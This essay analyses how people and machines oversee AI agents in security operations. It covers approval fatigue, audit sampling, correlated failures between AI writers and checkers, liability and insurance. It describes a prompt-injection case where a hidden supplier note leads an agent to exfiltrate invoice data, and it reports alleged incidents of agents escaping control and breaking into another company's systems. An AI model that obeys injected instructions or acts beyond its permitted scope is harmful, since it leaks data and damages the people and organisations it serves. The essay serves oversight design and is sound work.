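Low catch rates lead some people to oppose having humans approve individual actions at all. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in the aerospace industry, argues that people "merely serve as a rubber stamp" for fast agents. People caught more than half of the mistakes in several of these experiments, so his claim is too strong in general, but it may be true of a reviewer who has already answered hundreds of requests. A company could instead let the agent act and have people carefully audit a random sample of its actions afterwards.

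Suppose the company has 10,000 minutes to review 10,000 actions, 50 of which are wrong. Reviewers could spend one minute on every action or ten minutes on each of 1,000 chosen at random. The random sample would contain about five mistakes, and reviewers who catch 80% of them would find four. One-minute reviews of every action would find two or three mistakes at a catch rate of 5%, and about seven at 13.6%. They would find more than the sample only if they caught over 8% of mistakes, which is the sample's 80% catch rate multiplied by the one-tenth of actions it covers.

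Ghanem predicts that at high volume, auditing a sample of limited actions will catch more mistakes than approving each one, but presents this as a hypothesis to test. Whether it holds depends on how badly reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar result by modelling reviewers whose attention declines with each request. In that model, sending people more requests can make the outcome less safe, and the safest share to send them is below 100%. The paper does not include an experiment with people.

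Careful auditing is more valuable when mistakes share a cause. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and all 50 mistakes come from one outdated rule. Auditors who check 100 actions a day would take about three days on average to catch a mistake. If the company then corrects the rule, it prevents about 35 of the 50 mistakes. A hurried reviewer who refuses a request may also have caught a mistake, but is less likely to work out why the agent made it.

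Auditing a sample of actions afterward can't prevent immediate, permanent harm, such as when the agent attacks the wrong company or publishes stolen data. Auditors would never see nine in ten of these actions and would see the rest too late. Such actions need careful approval beforehand, or the agent should not be able to take them. They may be rare enough for prior approval to be practical. If they made up 0.8% of actions, as in Anthropic's records of its customers' agents, 80 of the 10,000 actions would need approval. At ten minutes each, that would take 800 minutes and leave 9,200 minutes for auditing the rest.

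### How checking skills fade

Catalini and colleagues expect people to become worse at checking work that agents have taken over. In a SOC, an analyst who has investigated hundreds of strange logins knows which records to open and which explanations are common. A beginner who leaves such investigations to an agent may never learn this.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants, where automation left operators responsible for handling abnormal conditions. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains that skills deteriorate without use, and that people need time to switch from watching a process to controlling it. Operators therefore have to take over in the hardest situations with little recent practice. AI assistance may add another difficulty, because people can mistake a clear explanation for their own understanding. *Trusting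 the Tool* mentions research in which people given fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

There is only weak evidence that using agents is already eroding security analysts' skills. Practitioners fear it, but nobody seems to have tested the same analysts' unaided skill before and after they began using an agent. Bono's trial offers an indirect clue. Analysts with at most a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than the others did. Bono attributes this to junior analysts handling more reports of suspicious emails in their daily work. If so, recent practice matters more than years in the job, and an agent that takes over those reports would remove the practice. Alternatively, junior analysts might simply be more inclined to call an email malicious.

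Banstola and colleagues studied an agent in a university SOC, where managers first had to judge that an analyst had enough experience to use it. The analysts they observed had therefore learned the work without the agent, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if a SOC gave one to new recruits.

The loss may not be large. Closing hundreds of nearly identical false alerts probably teaches little after the first few dozen, and a beginner might learn more from comparing their own investigation with a good one by an agent. Ghanem recommends scheduled practice without the machine and regular tests of how many planted faults each reviewer can find unaided. Ten alerts a week at half an hour each would take five hours, which is a significant amount of time for a small team but a modest one if those people are its main protection against the agent's mistakes.

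### Ways to improve review

#### Planting errors

A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known mistakes, as Bono and Anthropic did in their experiments. Counting the mistakes that reviewers find is not enough, because the company does not know how many they missed. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted mistakes, the true rate for mistakes of that kind is probably between 36% and 64%. Collecting 50 mistakes that an agent made on its own would require rechecking about 10,000 actions if the agent is wrong once in 200.

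Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Ghanem cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that people's vigilance recovered when a machine's reliability varied, but that evidence comes from older machines. The test's value also depends on which errors are planted. Catching an obviously destructive command is little evidence that a reviewer would notice a patch that blocks one exploit but leaves the flaw open.

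#### Judging before seeing the answer

*Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which people making decisions with AI help relied less on its wrong answers if they had to record their own judgement first. Ghanem proposes requiring this of people who review risky code and security actions, but no one has yet tested it directly in security.

Bono's figures suggest how much extra work there would be if analysts judged emails before seeing the agent's verdict. Suppose they review 100 emails that the agent called harmless, five of which are malicious. Without seeing the verdict, they would catch about four of the five but also flag 33 harmless emails, leaving 37 disagreements to settle. If they saw the verdict first, they would catch two or three and leave 16 disagreements. Judging first would therefore catch one or two more attacks but create about 21 more disagreements, which is easier to justify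 for a sample or for high-stakes decisions than for every email.

#### Showing the consequence

An approval request can look harmless in isolation. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the user can spot the problem only if they know where the file's contents came from.

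The researchers tested four displays with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
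| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The advantage of the last display over the full log might be due to chance. The last display was also no better than the full log when an unsafe request depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

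Real reviewers would find that far fewer than half the requests they see are unsafe. If 50 of 10,000 actions were mistakes, switching from the first display to the last would stop about 15 more mistakes but, at these rates, would also block about 580 more correct actions. Reviewers might block fewer correct actions if they did not expect half the requests to be unsafe, but they might also catch fewer mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task, and can increase it otherwise.

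#### Asking for fewer, weightier decisions

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving a plan once, instead of approving each step, as a way to reduce fatigue. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that they think harder about plans. But they may often reject a plan because they want something different, rather than because they have found a mistake. Reviewers also cannot catch later mistakes by reading a plan. In the invoice example, the plan could have been proper, because the agent went wrong only after reading the supplier's note.

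Setting rules in advance can also reduce the number of approval requests, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that it can lead people to block fewer of an agent's excessive actions. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. People who were asked about every action blocked about 60% of these seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They received 11 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions.

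The rules themselves let few of these actions through. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and when asked, they approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Having set rules may have made people feel protected, though the experiment did not test this. Yan also recruited some of this group later without random assignment, and some of the actions were things people might have welcomed, like a call to confirm a flight. Still, a SOC that marks most of its action envelope "ask first" would have the same problem, because its analysts would have to make most of the decisions one at a time.

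## Whether other machines can do the checking

If people catch only some of an agent's mistakes, and fewer as they tire, the checker may not need to be a person. A company needs an independent check, one that doesn't tend to fail on the same cases as the agent, and a machine might provide it far more cheaply. In the email-quarantine example, a $50 check by an analyst was worth its cost only if the agent was wrong more than 12.5% of the time. A 50-cent check by a second AI model with the same 80% catch rate would be worth its cost if the agent was wrong more than 0.125% of the time. But two models trained on largely the same code and text may make the same mistakes, and then the second would miss many of the first's.

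### When the writer and the checker fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

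Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separately written programs are likely to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Their model gives each input a difficulty, which is the share of all programmers whose programs would fail on it. Suppose programs fail on 1% of inputs on average. If every input is equally hard, two programs fail together on 0.01% of inputs. If instead 10% of programs fail on each of a tenth of the inputs and none fail on the rest, the average is still 1%, but two programs fail together on 0.1% of inputs, ten times as many. Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately written programs fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard, apart from inputs that never come up. Programmers who never copy from each other can still write programs that tend to fail together if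 they find the same things difficult.

Ghanem applied this reasoning to a writer and a checker. For any case x, let b(x) be the chance that the writer makes a mistake and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. The chance that a mistake escapes is then:

(average of b × average of t) + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss mistakes in the same cases where the writer tends to make them. It is negative if the checker tends to be better at catching mistakes in those cases than in others, and zero if there is neither pattern.

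Ghanem also proposed measuring the overlap with a ratio, ρ (rho), which is the share of work that is wrong and passes the check, divided by the share expected if the agent's mistakes and the checker's misses were independent. Suppose an AI agent makes a mistake in 2% of its patches. A second model misses 10% of the flaws that engineers plant in test code, but 40% of the agent's own. If the errors were independent, 0.2% of patches, or 20 in 10,000, would be wrong and pass. The actual share is 0.8%, or 80 in 10,000, so ρ is 4. The cost model should therefore use a catch rate of 60%, rather than the 90% measured on planted flaws.

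A high ρ may mean that the two models share blind spots, or only that the engineers planted easier flaws than the agent makes. The engineers can test this by giving both sets to a human reviewer who has not seen either model's output. If the reviewer also misses four times as many of the agent's own flaws as of the planted ones, difficulty is the more likely explanation. A poor checker can also have a low ρ. A model that misses half of both sets has a ρ of 1, but it would let through 100 bad patches in the example.

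Ghanem recommends measuring ρ separately for each type of flaw, and again whenever either model changes. That is hard when mistakes are rare. If an agent errs once in 10,000 actions, a million actions yield only about 100 mistakes to test the checker on, and someone has to find them first. Butler and Finelli similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently.

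### Evidence that programs and models share mistakes

The classic test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, from 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

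About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

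Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the roughly 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

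The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points, so these programs wrongly reported that the points did not fit. The mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in all three languages.

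Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote within each.

| Failures in a million inputs | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

The fall from 387 to 131 overstates how much voting helped, because one very bad program produced over half of all the failures. Without it, the average single program would have failed about 173 times. Voting works well against a program like that, since the other two usually outvote it. It doesn't help when two of the three make the same mistake, which is why the 95th percentile barely moved.

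Ghanem cites this experiment as evidence that shared failures cluster where a specification is hard or ambiguous. Ambiguity caused some of them, but the circle mistake was an error in geometry. A checker that had the geometry right could have caught it, and at least one agent had it right. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, so any one of them alone would have done as well as the best groups of three and better than the 32% of groups that failed at least once.

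*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across a wider range of tasks, using twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The figure fell to 24% when the same model wrote all five. Changing the instructions made little difference. The best pair of models solved 97% of the problems, slightly fewer than the 98% the strongest model solved alone. A company may therefore do better to pay for one check by a stronger model than for three by cheaper ones.

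Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault. Two AI reviewers that raise different objections may likewise be making the same underlying mistake.

#### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions and measured how much more often two models gave the same answer than their accuracy alone would predict. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

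The researchers also tested models as judges, which is closer to the work of a checker. Nine models marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form, 51% to 41%. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

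Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The tasks may explain the difference. A multiple-choice question has a few tempting wrong answers, while a program can go wrong in many ways. In the code study, the stronger models also avoided simple errors that several weaker ones shared. Neither study included the current generation of models, so it is unclear whether AI checkers are becoming more or less independent as models improve.

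Apart from the work on judges, these studies compare models doing the same job. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly measured whether models that write, defend and attack software share blind spots. The value of ρ for an AI reviewer of AI-written security patches is unknown.

### Checks that do not rely on a model's opinion

Some automatic checks don't rely on a model's judgement. A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of unusual inputs, often with a tool that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory. A code analyser searches the code for dangerous patterns without running it. A formal proof shows mathematically that the program obeys a written specification, and a computer checks every step.

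Ghanem argues that these tools are independent of a language model for the faults they cover. A patch that reads past the end of a list does so whether or not a model rates the code as correct. An attacker may get past two similar models with the same trick, such as a misleading comment in the code, but the comment has no effect on a crash test. The main weakness of these tools is that they cover only some kinds of fault.

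| Check | Security faults it can reveal | Faults it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Crash test | Memory errors that the test inputs trigger | Leaks of data that cause no crash, and errors on inputs it never tries |
| Code analyser | Known patterns, such as a user's text reaching a database command | Mistakes in a company's own permission or business rules |
| Formal proof | Any breach of the proved property, on every input | A wrong specification, or faults in hardware and other software that the proof assumes are sound |

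Suppose a hospital's specification lets all staff open every patient's record. A proof can show that the software enforces this rule. No test will crash and no analyser will find a dangerous pattern, but a receptionist can still read a colleague's psychiatric notes because the rule itself is wrong. If an agent writes both the program and the specification, the same misunderstanding can appear in both, and the proof will still succeed.

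An AI model could well notice that the hospital's rule is odd, but Ghanem argues for a human role at this point on the grounds of who is entitled to decide. Emergency doctors may need wide access, and the hospital has to weigh their needs against patients' privacy. A model can flag the rule and suggest a narrower one, but it has no authority to decide what the hospital wants.

Combining different kinds of check can therefore catch more than repeating one kind. Suppose half of the 200 bad patches in the earlier example contain memory errors and the other half contain permission mistakes. The AI reviewer misses 40% of each, so 80 get through. A second AI reviewer that missed the same errors would catch none of them. A crash test that catches 90% of the memory errors the AI missed would reduce the 80 to 44. Of these, 40 would be permission mistakes, so a human reviewer could concentrate on permissions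 and leave memory errors to the machines.

Outside programming, automatic checks usually cover the evidence for a decision rather than the decision. In a SOC, a simple program can confirm that a log entry cited by an agent exists and that the search covered the right machine and dates. Such a check would have exposed the invented web address in the university study. The program cannot establish whether a midnight login came from an attacker or an employee working late. Checking patches is easier to automate because people can write tests before the agent starts, as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge did.

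### AI that checks AI

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. In an extension of their theory, the cost to verify a task is that of a human check or an AI check, whichever is cheaper. AI checks get cheaper as computing power grows, so more work seems affordable to verify. But if the agent and the AI checker share blind spots, the work can drift further from what people want while the measured share of verified work stays the same.

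Their model simply assumes that shared blind spots multiply the rate of drift by a factor much larger than 1. The coding experiments support a weaker version of the warning, since combining different models still brought nearly half the benefit that independent models would have brought.

False confidence matters most when it changes a decision. Suppose the company in the earlier example is also considering paying a person $50 to review each patch after the AI check, and that the person would catch 80% of the bad patches the AI missed. Based on the planted flaws, the company expects two bad patches to remain in every 1,000. Reviewing 1,000 patches would cost $50,000 and prevent 1.6 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a bad patch costs more than about $31,000. In fact eight remain, so review would prevent 6.4 and is worthwhile if a bad patch costs more than about $7,800. If a bad patch costs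 $20,000, the company would wrongly skip the review. If it costs $2,000, skipping the review is right in either case, and the AI check is useful despite its blind spots.

A company can avoid this error by measuring the checker on the agent's real mistakes, but that requires a source of correct answers. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that a model's checks on its own work cannot detect errors it makes consistently. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that without correct answers to compare against, no method can guarantee a good estimate of how far a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy. In the paper's tests, models were still right more often when they were more confident, so confidence can help a company choose which cases to examine. But people or later events have to supply the correct answers for at least a sample.

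How a system uses a second source of evidence also matters. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) studied AI models that investigate network traffic using four detection tools, some of which the researchers had corrupted. A vote weighted by each tool's confidence was 99% accurate with one corrupted tool, about 45% accurate with two and always wrong with three. The researchers got better results when they used a separate source of evidence to test each claim than when they counted it as another vote. An attacker who controls most of the tools can decide the vote, but may be unable to alter the separate record that shows those tools are wrong.

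Replacing the AI checker with a person does not guarantee an independent check. Ghanem expects people and models to make different mistakes, partly because inputs designed to fool image classifiers have much less effect on people. That is weak evidence about reviewing patches or alerts. Independence also depends on how the company organises the review. In Bono's phishing trial, seeing the agent's wrong verdict made analysts 2.7 times as likely to miss a malicious email. A different model that is not given the agent's reasoning might be a more independent check than an analyst who reads it before deciding, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

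## Legal responsibility and insurance

A second AI model may catch more mistakes than a tired analyst, but nobody can sue it, dismiss it or make it pay compensation. The cost model leaves out this reason for companies to keep human approval, because it adds up everyone's losses regardless of who bears them.

### How liability changes the decision

Suppose a hospital pays a security contractor to watch its network. The contractor uses an AI agent bought from a software vendor, and the agent runs on another company's model. One night the agent mistakes a routine backup for an attacker copying data and isolates the server that holds patients' records. Doctors lose access for three hours, and one of them prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to.

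In the earlier live-attack example, where the agent was wrong 1% of the time, letting it act alone cost $1,000 per isolation on average and waiting for approval cost $2,250. If the contractor waits for the hospital's approval and a real attacker gets further, the hospital bears the damage. If the contractor's agent isolates the wrong server without approval, the hospital may demand the whole $100,000 from the contractor. The contractor therefore expects to lose $1,000 by letting the agent act alone and only $50 of an analyst's time by asking. So it asks, even though this costs the two organisations $1,250 more in total.

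A contract could change that by limiting the contractor's bill for a wrong isolation to less than $5,000, since asking for approval would then no longer save the contractor money. But an injured patient can bring a claim far larger than $100,000. With the other figures unchanged, waiting for approval becomes cheaper overall once a wrong isolation costs more than about $256,000 on average.

### Who could face a claim

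Courts do not treat an AI agent as a person who can owe damages, so any claim has to be against a company or a human being.

| Party | Possible claim | What would probably decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Negligence, by the patient | Whether it took reasonable care in using the agent and preparing for an outage |
| Contractor | Breach of contract, by the hospital | Which actions the contract allowed, and any cap on liability |
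| Software vendor | Breach of warranty, by the contractor; product liability, by the patient | The licence terms, and whether the product was defective |
| Model developer | Breach of contract, by the vendor; product liability, by the patient | The terms of use, and whether the model itself was defective |

The agent's mistake would not by itself prove that the hospital was careless. The patient's lawyers would ask who let an agent isolate a records server, what tests supported that decision and why doctors had no backup copy of the allergy list. A manager's approval would help the hospital if the manager had examined the evidence, but it could hurt if the log showed approval after four seconds.

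Software licences commonly cap what a vendor owes its customers, but the cap does not bind a patient who never signed the licence. US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product under product liability law. A new EU directive counts it as one and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The patient can also claim against the maker of a defective component, and the AI model could count as a component. The hospital cannot use the directive to recover its own lost income.

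Developers have also taken on some risk by contract. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Whether such a promise would help the hospital depends on who received it and which losses it covers.

Each company involved is better protected legally if a person approves the isolation, and more so if that person works for someone else. If the vendor's manual requires approval, the vendor can argue that a contractor who skipped it misused the product, while a contractor who obtained it can argue that the hospital made the decision. Approval therefore tends to fall to the hospital's on-call manager, who may know the least about how the agent reached its conclusion.

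### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. It does not require a person to approve every action, and it probably does not apply to most security agents. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of certain critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, but its explanatory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A security agent could still be covered if it also had a listed use, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would start for listed uses, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

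Another EU law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, is closer to the hospital's situation. It requires managers of essential organisations, including many hospitals, to approve and oversee security measures, and national law must allow authorities to hold those managers liable. Managers are responsible for the policy under which the agent acts but need not approve each isolation, so approving an action envelope could meet their duty. In the United States, federal health-privacy rules require hospitals to plan for emergencies that make patient records unavailable, but do not specify who approves containment.

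Ghanem argues that current governance instruments do not allow organisations to delegate accountability to a machine. This argument does not rule out delegating the action itself, as long as a person or company still answers for it.

National cyber agencies recommend more than these laws require. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks, restrict what agents can reach and keep human approval for high-impact actions. In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and turbines. The guidance leaves responsibility for safety with people and recommends keeping them in the loop. Neither document is binding, but a patient's lawyers could cite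 such advice as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 make it an offence to access a computer without authorisation, if the person had the required knowledge or intent. The hospital had authorised the contractor to act on its servers, so mistakenly isolating one would normally be a civil matter. If the agent had followed a connection and shut down an outside laboratory's server, the hospital's permission would not have covered it. An analyst's approval would not have changed this, because only the laboratory could give permission. Prosecutors would still have to prove a person's state of mind, which is difficult when nobody knew what the agent was doing. It would be easier if someone had kept the agent running after it had previously strayed beyond the hospital's servers.

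### California's case against OpenAI

A court may soon consider how closely a developer has to supervise its own agents. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading customers and the public about its safeguards and monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI's practices endanger the public and are therefore a public nuisance under state law. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to those practices and make the company give up any profits from them.

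The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered subpoenas with little beyond public information. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports published since the incident.

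No court has ruled on these allegations. A judge or jury would have to decide whether OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, and whether faulty tests that harmed particular organisations also endangered the public enough to count as a nuisance. It is also likely to matter when OpenAI should have realised what was happening. The complaint alleges that the company ignored or missed warning signs in the preceding weeks. On-call staff advised letting the run continue after the alert of 27 June, which gives this claim some support. Human supervision can therefore add to a company's legal exposure, because it leaves a record of what people knew and chose not to stop.

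A victory for California would not settle who pays in the hospital case, because the suit concerns a developer's own tests and seeks court orders and penalties rather than compensation for the organisations attacked. In the same month, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and ask for an injunction.

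Congress could clarify developers' liability. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The laboratory whose server the agent shut down would plausibly count as a third party, but the hospital less clearly would, because it chose to use the agent. The Act is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

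### How insurers treat agents' mistakes

Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered losses caused by AI because they did not exclude them. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this with the early years of hacking, when insurers paid for data breaches they had not factored into premiums. Insurers responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies, and Lyons sees the same happening with AI, but faster.

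The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional AI exclusions in January 2026. The form for products liability, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code, so an agent that writes commands fits the definition. The form makes no exception for actions that a person approved, so a vendor with this exclusion could not rely on human approval to restore cover for the patient's injury. The vendor might argue that the injury arose from the manager's decision instead of the AI. Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach.

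The exclusions are spreading but are far from universal. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a coverage lawyer who has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

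Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying their wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Their policies usually pay after a security event, such as unauthorised access. The hospital's agent used access it had been given and there was no attacker, so there may have been no such event. Some insurers may decide that cyber policies don't cover a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed". The insurer QBE says it still pays when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

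The patient's injury is harder to insure than the hospital's lost income. Cyber policies do not cover bodily injury, according to *How AI Is Creating New Commercial Insurance Coverage Gaps*, a page by Zywave, which sells software to insurers. The law firm Fenwick notes that technology errors-and-omissions policies could cover liability for software failures, but these often exclude bodily injury too. A vendor whose product liability policy excludes AI could therefore have no insurance that covers the patient's injury. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL offer specialist AI cover, but it focuses on risks such as poor model performance, invented answers and copyright claims.

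#### Whether insurers require human approval

Insurers influence supervision mainly through advice and application forms. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* tells buyers to document how they govern AI and who is responsible for it. The law firm Lathrop GPM, in *The AI Coverage Gap*, recommends strengthening human supervision and approval because it expects closer scrutiny when policies are renewed. Neither recommendation is a condition of cover.

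An insurer can nevertheless hold a company to its answers to the insurer's questions. Zywave warns that failing to disclose the use of AI can give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The customer agreed to the cancellation. A hospital that tells its insurer a person approves every containment action, and then lets an agent isolate servers without approval, would be taking a similar risk.

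Armilla's head of AI policy, by contrast, told TPI Media Group that the purpose of using advanced AI is largely to replace human assistance and oversight. Armilla insures companies that use AI this way, so it benefits if they need less supervision and more insurance.

### Whether a named approver is really accountable

People who favour a named approver argue that someone who must later explain a decision has a reason to demand evidence and refuse a bad request. If no one is named, the companies involved can blame each other, and a patient harmed by the agent's action may spend years finding out who allowed it.

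Critics reply that the approver may be blamed without having had any real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

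The threat of blame can improve checking if the penalty is large enough. The analyst in the earlier example faced the equivalent of a $1,000 penalty for a missed mistake, but would find it worthwhile to check an agent that is wrong 1% of the time only if the penalty were above $6,250. If managers punish only wrongful isolations, the analyst also has a reason to delay correct ones, because others will be blamed for the damage the attacker does.

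The critics are right about an on-call manager who gets a one-line request at 2 a.m. and can formally refuse it, but has neither the time nor the evidence to judge. It makes more sense to hold accountable the person who sets the limits on what the agent may do. They can examine test results, exclude the records server, limit how many machines the agent may isolate and pay for enough staff. If they choose badly, the mistake is clearly theirs. An approver can be accountable in the same way only if the company gives them time and evidence and does not penalise reasonable refusals.

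### What insured agent work would change

If an insurer or vendor paid for an agent's wrong actions, companies could rely less on human approval to protect them from blame. In the live-attack example, an insurer that added 30% to the expected harm for its costs and profit would charge $1,300 per isolation, well below the $2,250 cost of waiting. The contractor would no longer need the hospital's approval to avoid a ruinous bill. But the patient would still have received the wrong drug, and a fully insured company has less reason to prevent the next mistake.

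An insurer would therefore probably demand reliable logs and limits on the agent's access, and require the customer to pay part of each loss. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor plans both to monitor all of a company's agents, blocking bad actions, and to cover the remaining risk with its own money. People would then spend less time approving individual actions and more time setting and auditing controls.

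Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of business, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service", to become more valuable as agents make the work cheap. They predict that companies will sell outcomes instead of software, and that those able to price and absorb the risk of failure will have an advantage. But insurers have few past claims to help them estimate that risk, so early premiums may be too high to make unsupervised work attractive, or too low for insurers to sustain.

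Shared failures are a more serious obstacle. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same agent, and each has a 1% chance per year that the agent wrongly isolates a system, at a cost of $1 million. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in an average year and very rarely more than $20 million. If they all come from one faulty update, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but $1 billion is about 7% of the worldwide cyber insurance market, which Munich Re put at nearly $15 billion for 2025. Claims Journal reports that some insurers are already discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organisations. Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

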